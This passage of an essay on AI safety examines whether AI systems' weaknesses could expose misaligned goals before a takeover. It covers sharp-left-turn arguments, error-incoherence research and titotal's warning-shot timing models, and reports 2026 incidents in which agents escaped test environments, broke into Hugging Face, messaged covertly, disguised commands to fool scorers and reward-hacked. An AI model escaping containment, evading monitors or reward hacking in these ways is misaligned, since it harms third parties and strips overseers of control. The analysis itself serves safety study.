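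Soares's explanation is that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons have a simple logical structure and apply widely, as the rules of arithmetic apply to anything people count. He compares good abilities to a well that systems slide into from many directions. In his view, the system's goal can still vary, because no similarly strong well draws it towards the goal the developers intended.

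In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, Byrnes (2025) quotes a related argument from Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training can correct the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that scores well in all the training cases and goes wrong only outside them. If the dust-collecting robot believes that stairs are flat, it will soon find out that they aren't. But in a building without accessible flowerpots, it will never be penalized for pursuing dust.

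*Will capabilities generalise more*, Ramana Kumar's 2022 list of arguments on both sides, includes the argument that abilities have a much shorter description than alignment. This matters because neural network training favors simple solutions. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* uses this preference to explain why a model that acts smart in training tends to keep acting smart elsewhere, though the preference does less to keep it acting in line with human values. It also says the main trouble is unlikely to come from models being confused about what their supervisors want, so a model could understand the intended goal in a new situation and still not pursue it.

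Soares also expects the restraints that developers train into a system to weaken as it becomes more capable. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. The company teaches them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid stripmining in Minecraft and to give correct answers to moral questions. This works until the sharp left turn. A highly capable system can work out that staying switched on would help with almost any objective, and Soares expects that reasoning to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

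*Sharp Left Turn*, a later post that supports Soares, stresses that his claim is about the mechanism, not just the observation that abilities have generalized better so far. Experiments like CoinRun therefore show that the result is possible but don't test his explanation for it. Soares acknowledged that his view is hard to test, because he thinks we already have most of the advance evidence. He wrote that good answers to moral questions from language models would be weak evidence either way. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn.

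### Evolution and its critics

The argument's main real-world example is human evolution. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an individual's genes through its own offspring and its relatives. Apes spread their genes by eating and having sex, without any concept of fitness. Humans became able to reason about fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares sees this as a case in which abilities generalized far beyond the setting that produced them but the goal did not.

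Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), rejected the comparison with evolution. As Byrnes summarizes his argument, humans pulled ahead because they could pass ideas to one another at a far higher rate than other animals. Language models already take in human ideas at a high rate, so they have no similar jump to make. Byrnes agrees that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thinks Pope leaves out that progress also requires judging which ideas make sense and building on the good ones. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. Byrnes expects future AI systems to be able to make this kind of progress in any field.

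He tells a story in which a designer called Ev takes the place of evolution. She builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Like an AI programmer, she chooses the learning algorithm and the rewards. She makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant, checks that her humans do well in Africa at that time, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. She had never made genetic fitness an explicit goal in their minds, and this mattered far more once they could remake their surroundings.

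Byrnes also describes a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who think the outcome is better for evolution than Soares suggests. Humans have not died out, most still want children, and they might someday spread through the universe. The story doesn't specify exactly what Ev wanted, so we can't tell whether she would be pleased. Byrnes argues that she would be surprised, even though she designed the drives herself and tested the result.

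Weakness in unfamiliar domains offers more protection against distribution shifts that come from outside than against those an AI creates itself. Humans created their own shift when they learned to make ice cream and then faced the choice of whether to eat it. An AI that reaches an unfamiliar situation through its own inventions has already shown considerable competence. If a wrong goal first appears there, the AI will not be as helpless as a robot whose owner has carried it into a strange building.

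Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment is likely to generalize further than abilities. In Byrnes's summary, people find it much easier to know what they want than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If training can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do. An AI that is unsure can ask a person or act conservatively.

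*Will capabilities generalise more* includes an exchange about another common reason for pessimism, which is that nobody has found a source of feedback whose outputs are safe to maximize. The reply is that a trained AI need not be trying to maximize its feedback. Penalizing it for lying makes it less likely to lie in similar situations, but what it learns might be honesty or something quite alien. This reply weakens the argument that training must produce a dangerous maximizer, but it does not show that the AI's learned goal will persist in a new situation.

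Much of the disagreement is about how closely people will supervise the AI. Byrnes thinks many optimists picture a person involved at almost every step, who can say what they want whenever a new option comes up, while pessimists picture an AI that keeps discovering new options for a long time without detailed approval. He finds the second picture more realistic and is mostly pessimistic. But Millidge's argument is strongest for a preference that training has made robust, and Soares's is strongest for one that training never really put in place, so both could be right about different systems. Developers have little need of a capability margin if Millidge is right about their AI, but if Soares is right, the margin disappears when they need it most.

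### What competence in many situations requires

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under many distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score.

A causal model describes which things cause others, as well as which tend to occur together. Suppose rain wets both the doormat and the hallway floor of an apartment building. A cleaning robot can do well by fetching a mop whenever it finds the mat damp. But if someone spills a drink on the mat, the floor stays dry, and a robot that knows only the correlation will fetch the mop unnecessarily. To handle both situations, the robot has to know that a wet mat does not make the floor wet.

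The proof works by reading this knowledge off the agent's choices. Suppose the robot has to choose between a mop and a broom before it can see the floor. The mop earns 1 point if the floor is wet, the broom earns 1 if it is dry, and the wrong tool earns nothing. We want to find out how likely the robot thinks the floor is to be wet on an ordinary day, a probability we call w. We tell the robot that on a fraction m of days a sprinkler will soak the floor for certain, so that the total chance of a wet floor is

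m + (1 − m) × w

We then raise m until the robot switches from the broom to the mop. A robot with no regret switches when the total reaches 0.5. If that happens at m = 0.375, w must be 0.2. A robot whose regret can be as high as 0.05 points might switch a little early or late, so our estimate of w could fall between about 0.16 and 0.24. Richens and Everitt showed that an observer can use this method to recover the whole causal model of whatever influences the score, and that the error shrinks to zero as the regret does.

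The theorem requires that the agent know which shift has occurred, as our robot knows about the sprinkler. The set of shifts must be large and include changes to each relevant part of the environment and mixtures of those changes. No single decision can be best in every case, because if mopping were always best, the robot would not need to know anything about floors. The decision must also affect the score directly without changing anything else the score depends on. Even then, the result excludes a negligible set of special cases.

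An agent without a good enough causal model must therefore do badly under at least some of these shifts. This applies to a misaligned agent too, if we measure regret by the goal it is actually pursuing. Developers could in principle rely on this weakness, because no training method can make up for the missing knowledge across the whole set of shifts.

But they would not know in which situations the agent is weak. It might do badly only under some harmless shift, and a catastrophe might require it to succeed in just one situation. The assumption about decisions also excludes many of the plans people worry about most, because in those plans the AI's earlier actions change the conditions on which its later success depends. For example, an AI might first disable a monitor and then do what the monitor would have prevented.

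Causal knowledge is also useful for more than one goal. A robot that knows what makes floors wet can use that knowledge to dry them or flood them. The theorem therefore fits Soares's picture in one respect, since broad competence requires accurate beliefs about the world but does not determine what the agent does with them. But the theorem guarantees knowledge only of things that affect the score. A wrong goal that depends on something else, such as what happens to soil when a pot tips, may require knowledge the agent never needed in training.

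### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A commenter under Mikulik's note expected capability failures to disappear as models grow and alignment failures to get worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence on a similar question. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They generally ran each model on each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

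error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, in which a model tries to fix real software problems and automatic tests check its code. Models with the same average score on a task can differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a task has two tests and a model's code passes one of them on average. If it always passes the same test and always fails the other, its error-incoherence is 0. If it passes each test half the time, the error on each is 0.5, made up of a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

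Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025, on coding, multiple-choice and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. The researchers say their most robust finding is that errors on long tasks come mostly from variation between attempts.

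Longer reasoning could simply be a sign of a harder question. To check this, the researchers compared runs on the same question, separating those with longer reasoning than the model's median from those with shorter reasoning. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. This doesn't fully rule out an effect of the questions, because some may have several answers that a long argument can make plausible but only one that a short argument can. The extra incoherence would then be due to the questions as much as to the models.

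The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), pointed out that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five question groups and rose slightly on the hardest. The researchers now describe the relationship as inconsistent in their summary.

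They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps. This result gives only limited support to the idea that goals are more robust than abilities, because the training had only one target. It had nothing like a coin that was always beside the end wall, so the networks had no rival goal to learn. RobertM added that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal.

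His objection applies to the whole method, because bias and variance do not correspond to wrong goals and incompetence. A robot that jams against the same threshold every day has an error-incoherence of 0, although it is merely incompetent. A robot that empties a different flowerpot every day has a steady goal, but it would seem incoherent if we scored it by which plants survived. For a single pass-or-fail test, the measure equals the pass rate. A model that passes 95 percent of the time scores 0.95 and one that passes 5 percent scores 0.05, so the better model gets the higher incoherence score.

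One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and had overstated some of the implications for alignment. They also said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues also raise a caveat that matters more for the capability margin than the dispute over names. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate where an objective is badly specified, as models improve and the other sources of error shrink. Their results therefore mainly describe how models fail at tasks with well-defined correct answers, and are weaker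 evidence about how well a model would carry out a wrong goal it had learned in training.

### How much protection scattered failure gives

A misaligned AI that behaves incoherently may still be effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a rule of thumb suggested by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the experiments: the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If the total is 100 and the fraction is 30 percent, the result is 30. A later system with a total of 300 that applies only 20 percent coherently gets 60, so it is twice as effective even though it is less coherent.

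Scattered failures also protect people less than consistent ones when the AI can try again. Suppose a robot gets over the threshold on one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A robot that always jams still has no chance after 20 attempts. Consistent inability is therefore a better barrier, even though Hägele and colleagues would count the failures of the robot that always jams as more coherent.

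Averaging several attempts can also reduce the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.23. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which often cannot be undone. But an AI could compare many drafts of a plan before acting on one.

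Some of the scatter may be even easier to remove. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that most of the scatter in long runs comes from models losing track of information they met early on. It proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the model makes its decision and checking whether the failure goes away, but it reports no results. If the prediction is right, a well-timed reminder would restore much of the missing competence, whichever goal the model was pursuing.

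Erratic behavior makes a model a poor candidate for containment, but it helps with detection because it gives testers more chances to see what the model might do. If a model attempts something harmful in 5 percent of runs, a tester who runs it 30 times has about a 79 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt, provided that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

An AI's limitations would be a more reliable safeguard if they were consistent, for example if the AI lacked a piece of causal knowledge that every harmful plan available to it required. A robot that has not learned that soil spills out of a tipped flowerpot has no reason to tip one over for dust, no matter how many times it plans its route. But it could learn this the first time it knocks a pot over by accident.

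## Detecting a misaligned AI by its failed attempts

When a robot knocks over a flowerpot on its way to the soil, it learns from the mistake, but the crash may also show its owner what the robot was doing. Failed attempts can reveal a misaligned AI in the same way only if they happen early enough for people to respond.

The fullest case for expecting such failures is *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), a forum post by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The title comes from a video in which an online gamer charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning, and gets the whole team killed. Similarly, titotal argues, a foolish AI could attack humanity too early and ruin the plans of more capable AIs, though titotal warns that all of this is speculation about technology that does not exist yet.

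### Why failures might come first

Developers test an AI on the work they want from it and fix the flaws they find there. Flaws elsewhere can survive because developers have no reason to look for them. titotal compares this to Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, whose belief in conspiracy theories didn't harm his chess. An AI designed to make paperclips might similarly have a poor grasp of geopolitics. There is no training data for some of what a takeover would require, such as running a secret global conspiracy.

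In titotal's view, an AI would need far more ability to succeed against the whole of humanity than to escape its developers' control and try to seize power. He therefore expects many AI systems to be capable of attempting a takeover but not of succeeding. A commenter suggested that the gap could be wide because the early steps of a takeover, such as persuading someone to grant access, resemble things AI systems already practice, while the later steps are much further from their training.

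Combining ability with motive gives titotal's four cases:

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Could not succeed** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
| **Could succeed** | Friendly superman | Human extinction |

This table sorts AI systems by the abilities and goals they end up with, which Mikulik's two axes do not. titotal notes that the four cases are not equally likely and that the table's two axes may be linked. A weak AI might not try to take over because it correctly judges that it would fail. If most weak AIs made that judgment, there would be few warning shots.

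One of titotal's hypothetical futures shows how he expects failed attempts to help. At first, only one advanced AI in a million is friendly, and only one in a billion could conquer the world. Almost every AI could therefore rebel and fail, and even if only a small fraction do, everyone learns of the danger. Governments impose controls and companies pay for safety research, so one AI in a thousand is friendly in the next generation, and half are in the one after that. The share that could conquer the world stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring cancels out the gains in ability. In titotal's view, humanity wins if the difficulty of takeover increases faster than AI systems' ability to achieve it.

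The weakest premise is that the skills needed for a takeover will lie outside an AI's training. One reader pointed out that companies will want AI systems that can plan strategy, manage large organizations, break into computers and get people to do things, and that a takeover would require many of the same skills. titotal agreed that an AI with broad training would be more dangerous than one that only solves math problems, but he expects any training method to leave gaps. An AI's plan could still succeed despite such gaps. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that the chess program Stockfish can beat any human, although it misjudges some positions that a beginner can judge correctly.

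### Errors the AI cannot undo or hide

titotal thinks any takeover plan would be long and would depend on unpredictable people. A little arithmetic shows how quickly small error rates add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, all of which have to work, and each works with the same probability regardless of the others. At 95 percent per step, the whole plan works 0.95³² of the time, or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, it works about 72 percent of the time. An AI that looks only slightly more reliable on single tasks is therefore nearly four times as likely to complete the plan.

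Errors also matter much less if the AI can try again. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, the plan works only 3 percent of the time. If the AI can retry each step once without penalty, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1 percent of the time. The plan's chance of success then rises to 72 percent, even though the AI is no more skillful.

The argument therefore depends on errors the AI can neither undo nor hide. A robot that bumps into a threshold can back up and try again, but it can't put a broken flowerpot back together. titotal expects some irreversible errors because he doubts an AI could work out everything in advance by calculation. For instance, he doesn't believe it could design a working nanotechnology factory without a long series of experiments. Those would take time, some would go wrong, and people watching for them might notice.

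People also have to recognize that the failure was part of a harmful plan. Suppose the first 8 of the 32 steps look innocent, such as gathering information, so that only a failure after them would reveal the plan. The last column of this table divides the chance of a recognizable failure by the chance of success. With repeated independent attempts, this ratio is the average number of warnings people would get before the first success.

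| Each step works | Plan fails in steps 1–8 | Plan fails later | Plan succeeds | Warnings before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 40% | 3% | 11.5 |
| 95% | 34% | 47% | 19% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 8% | 20% | 72% | 0.3 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how quickly this protection can disappear. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of success at each step, people could ignore several warnings and still have time to act. At 99 percent, its first attempt is more likely to succeed than to fail in a recognizable way.

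### The first AI to act

In titotal's timing model, a thousand malevolent AIs are secretly preparing to attack. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, say 80 percent, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so most are roughly right.

The date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. Among a thousand guesses, the lowest is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so we should expect the first attack after about 10 − 3.24 × 2 = 3.5 years. In titotal's simulations, the most common result was about 3.8 years, and the first attack never came close to year 10.

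The first attack is premature unless every AI guesses at least 10 years. Each AI does so half the time, so with n AIs, the chance that the first attack is not premature is 0.5ⁿ.

| Number of AIs | Average time of the first attack | Chance that it is not premature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

titotal also simulated a world in which developers release new versions over five years, instead of all the AIs starting at the same time. Over that period, the preparation an AI needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses falls from 3 years to 1. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. An overconfident early version attacked before the later versions, which could have won.

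He did find a case in which the AIs win. When he spread the releases over 50 years and had the required preparation fall from 100 years to 1, the first attack came from a late, competent version. When he started from 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again. The rough explanation is that the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses began at 10 years in both cases. An early version whose guess is three standard deviations too low attacks in year 70 if the average is 100, long after the last and best versions have come out. If the average is 70, it attacks in year 40, before they exist. So if early AIs know that they need a very long time and their successors improve quickly, early failures come too late to help.

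All of these models assume that the AIs make their mistakes independently, but copies of one AI would probably misjudge things in similar ways. Suppose that 90 percent of the variance in the thousand guesses is shared and 10 percent is particular to each AI. Nobody has measured the true share, which could be quite different. The individual part then has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 2, or about 0.63 years, and the lowest guess is only about 2 years below the shared estimate. The first attack comes after about 8 years on average. If the shared estimate is more than about 2 years too high, which happens about 14 percent of the time, even the AI with the lowest guess prepares for long enough.

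A thousand such copies therefore give about as much warning as three independent AIs. Separately trained models may differ more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, for example, developed different preferences even when only the random seed varied. But if a few companies' models do most of the world's AI work, there will be far fewer independent chances for one to blunder than there are AIs in use.

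### Whether a weak AI would wait

An AI that knows its estimate is uncertain can allow for that by waiting longer. If each of the thousand independent AIs waits seven years longer than its guess, the first attack comes after 10.5 years on average, and the early warnings mostly disappear. One commenter observed that few people attempt crimes that would send them to prison, and that even psychopaths who don't care about the harm wait until they expect to get away with it. Another expected an AI to know its weak skills and avoid plans that rely on them.

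titotal replied that not every AI will be so cautious and that none can wait forever. Its developers might discover it, or replace it with a new version that has a different goal. A rival AI might also win first. He modeled this by dividing the AI's chance of defeating humanity by the number of AIs competing for the prize:

chance of final success = chance of defeating humanity ÷ number of AIs

Suppose there is one AI at the start, with a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity. If that chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, then after five years the AI's chance of final success is 32 percent ÷ 7.6, or about 4.2 percent, so it is better for the AI to wait. If the growth rates are swapped, the chance is 7.6 percent ÷ 32, or about 0.24 percent, so it is best for the AI to attack at once. AIs that improve slowly are therefore the least likely to win but have the most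 reason to attack early.

This reply works only if AIs put fixed goals ahead of almost everything else. titotal adopted that assumption from the people he was arguing with, and he doubts it. An AI with more flexible goals might not care if its developers replaced it, so it would have no reason to attack early. It would also have less reason to attack at all. But if it were misaligned, it could do smaller harms for a long time without ever making a dramatic mistake.

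The AIs could also cooperate, sharing what they know until they are ready. titotal thinks such alliances would collapse, and gives an example in which two AIs each choose whether to strike the other or keep growing. If both grow, each has a 50 percent chance of final victory. If only one strikes, it has a 51 percent chance and the other has 10 percent. If both strike, each has a 20 percent chance. Each AI does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But striking a cooperative partner gains only one percentage point, so a little trust or a small penalty for betrayal would reverse the result.

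Another commenter doubted that much would change if an AI rushed its attack because of rival AIs. If the rivals are aligned, people will soon have powerful help and may not need the warning a failed attack would give. If the rivals are also misaligned, the warning is useful only if people respond extremely quickly. titotal replied that a failed attack brings money into safety research and makes the next attack harder. Whether this happens depends on how people interpret the failure.

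### Whether people would take the failure seriously

The first AI to attack is likely to be the worst at judging its chances, and it may be just as bad at attacking, so people might laugh at it and relax. titotal accepts that this could happen if there were only a few rogue AIs, but he cannot imagine people ignoring a series of attacks that kept getting stronger.

But people have to judge whether an event is a warning shot, and some may see only a small bug that engineers can patch. Patching can even make matters worse. If a robot's owner responds to the broken flowerpot by improving the robot's grip, the next attempt on the plants will be quieter.

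People can also wrongly infer misalignment from an aligned AI's error. titotal points out that an aligned AI could cause a public scare through a mistake, such as a military drone that bombs a paintball game because it takes the players for soldiers. He counts this as a warning shot too, since it would turn people against careless AI development. He cites the decades of airport security after the September 11 attacks, and the effect of Chernobyl on nuclear power, as evidence that a limited disaster can change policy. As a sign of misalignment, however, the drone's mistake would be a false alarm, because the drone had the goal its developers intended.

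### The Hugging Face break-in

Several companies reported in 2026 that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, had broken into or misused other people's systems. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced several models' usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environments, and most of those behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

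| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet, both against the rules | A team at OpenAI, though the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| July 4 | Overloaded an internal OpenAI software service | OpenAI's security team, which repaired the service and let testing resume |
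| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face, which announced the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring |

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and access keys it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized the two companies were looking at the same incident. It announced this on July 21. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the start of the break-in, but about eight weeks had passed since a team at OpenAI first saw the agents breaking the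 rules.

The July 4 outage was a visible failure of the kind titotal hopes for. The security team treated it as a security problem, and its repairs happened to erase the agents' messages. By July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate and get online. In terms of the 32-step plan, OpenAI had let them retry a failed step without penalty.

OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to four patterns: cheating to get higher scores (reward hacking), persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

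METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. One of the three worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Ajeya Cotra, who took part, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents already had a way to work out every answer to their tasks, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, which surprised Cotra because she had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

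That belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores. The agents were skilled at breaking into computers, which was what the test measured, but knew little about the test itself. Their ignorance protected no one, since it led them to attack another company, but it did expose them. If they had understood the scorer, they could have handed in the answers they had obtained by cheating, and OpenAI might have seen only a high score.

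This only partly fits titotal's argument. As he would expect, a mistake led misaligned agents to do something conspicuous, but their attack did not fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. People found out because the agents made little effort to hide.

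Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden better. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised one command as another. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but the same trick would work on people reading the transcripts. The investigators discovered it on their second-to-last day. Cotra considers the incident a major warning shot and is unsure whether another as clear will come before it is too late. She also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to an AI takeover. That is one investigator's impression, and no one has a way to measure it.

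The incident is also evidence against titotal's expectation that AIs will betray one another. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some volunteered for experiments that would help the group but set back their own tasks. But these agents were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, so they had much less reason to fight than AIs with incompatible goals would. They also did not always cooperate. One complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring its requests to pause. According to comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, another called what was happening malicious and refused to take part.

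OpenAI also described the incident as a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed training its most advanced models and put more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. Its technical report groups the planned changes under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so OpenAI treated the break-in as more than a flaw in its network. To that extent, titotal's prediction about how people would respond came true, but only after a break-in at another company, because the signs in May and the outage in July had not been enough to prompt this response.

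### Other incidents in 2026

In two earlier cases, AI models escaped from misconfigured test environments. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists breaches between April and July in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment supplied by an outside company and got into the systems of three organizations. In May, one of Google's Gemini models escaped and broke into three companies. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, at least two months after the first breach, and that Meta reported similar behavior by its models.

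The AI did not fail through lack of skill in either case. The configuration errors explain how the models got online, but not why they broke into other people's systems once online. Developers learned something about the models' behavior because their own precautions failed, and a model that behaves this way in a well-sealed test might leave no such evidence.

An incident is harder to classify when its cause isn't reported. Tribune Online reports that in June an OpenAI research agent accessed a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but doesn't explain why. The agent may have been pursuing a wrong goal, or it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

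On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The agents had sent the tip in July, at least ten weeks earlier. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) covered a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed.

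An incident on October 20 looks more like the clumsy attempts titotal had in mind. The research company Trajectory Labs wanted to see how agents behave when a task is impossible. It told them to get the official answers to nonexistent math problems, supposedly from a test owned by the research organization Epoch AI, and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and private records, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Epoch AI noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages and more than 36,000 automated requests.

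The agents persisted largely because they had been instructed never to stop, but nobody had told them to attack a website or pose as Epoch AI's employees, and they did both. They weren't stealthy, but they had some skill. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognized the copy and found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The incident reached the press on November 16, almost four weeks after it happened.

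On November 18 OpenAI disclosed an attempt that stopped before it did any harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. This was about the best kind of warning people could hope for, since the intended action was recognizable and nobody got hurt. Even so, OpenAI was uncertain about the cause, though it suspected a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

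Observers interpret these events differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. Tribune Online blames excessive permissions, infrastructure failures and reward hacking, and says the agents do not act out of malice. These accounts are compatible, because an agent can pursue a goal its developers didn't intend without being malicious. But they suggest different remedies, and someone who sees only a permissions problem will tighten the permissions without correcting the agent's goal.

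Slow and incomplete disclosure makes it harder to decide who is right. The security company Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24 percent of cases and named the exact model and version in 12 percent. Manifold sells protection against such incidents. Its list also omits any that nobody has noticed or reported, so the true delays may well be longer.

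METR has proposed that independent investigators establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running and whether the agents tried to deceive people. They would also look for the training that rewarded the behavior and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such an inquiry could take weeks or months, compared with the six days the outside researchers had at OpenAI. METR's list also includes whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. Investigators can't answer that from the record of a single failure and would have to put the agent in those circumstances.

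## Exploiting weak points in a system stronger than its opponents

Investigators can create the circumstances they want to test. People could likewise try to lead a dangerous AI into the few situations it handles badly, even if it outclassed them at almost everything. The best evidence that this can work comes from the board game Go, which the strongest programs play far better than any human.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position, and the program searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search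 in visits and estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 100 visits per move.

### Training an opponent for one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

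The researchers trained the adversary using KataGo's own method, but had it play a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan around bad moves that KataGo was likely to make.

The adversary's network began with random numbers and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers first had it play an early version of KataGo from partway through its training. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually let KataGo search further ahead.

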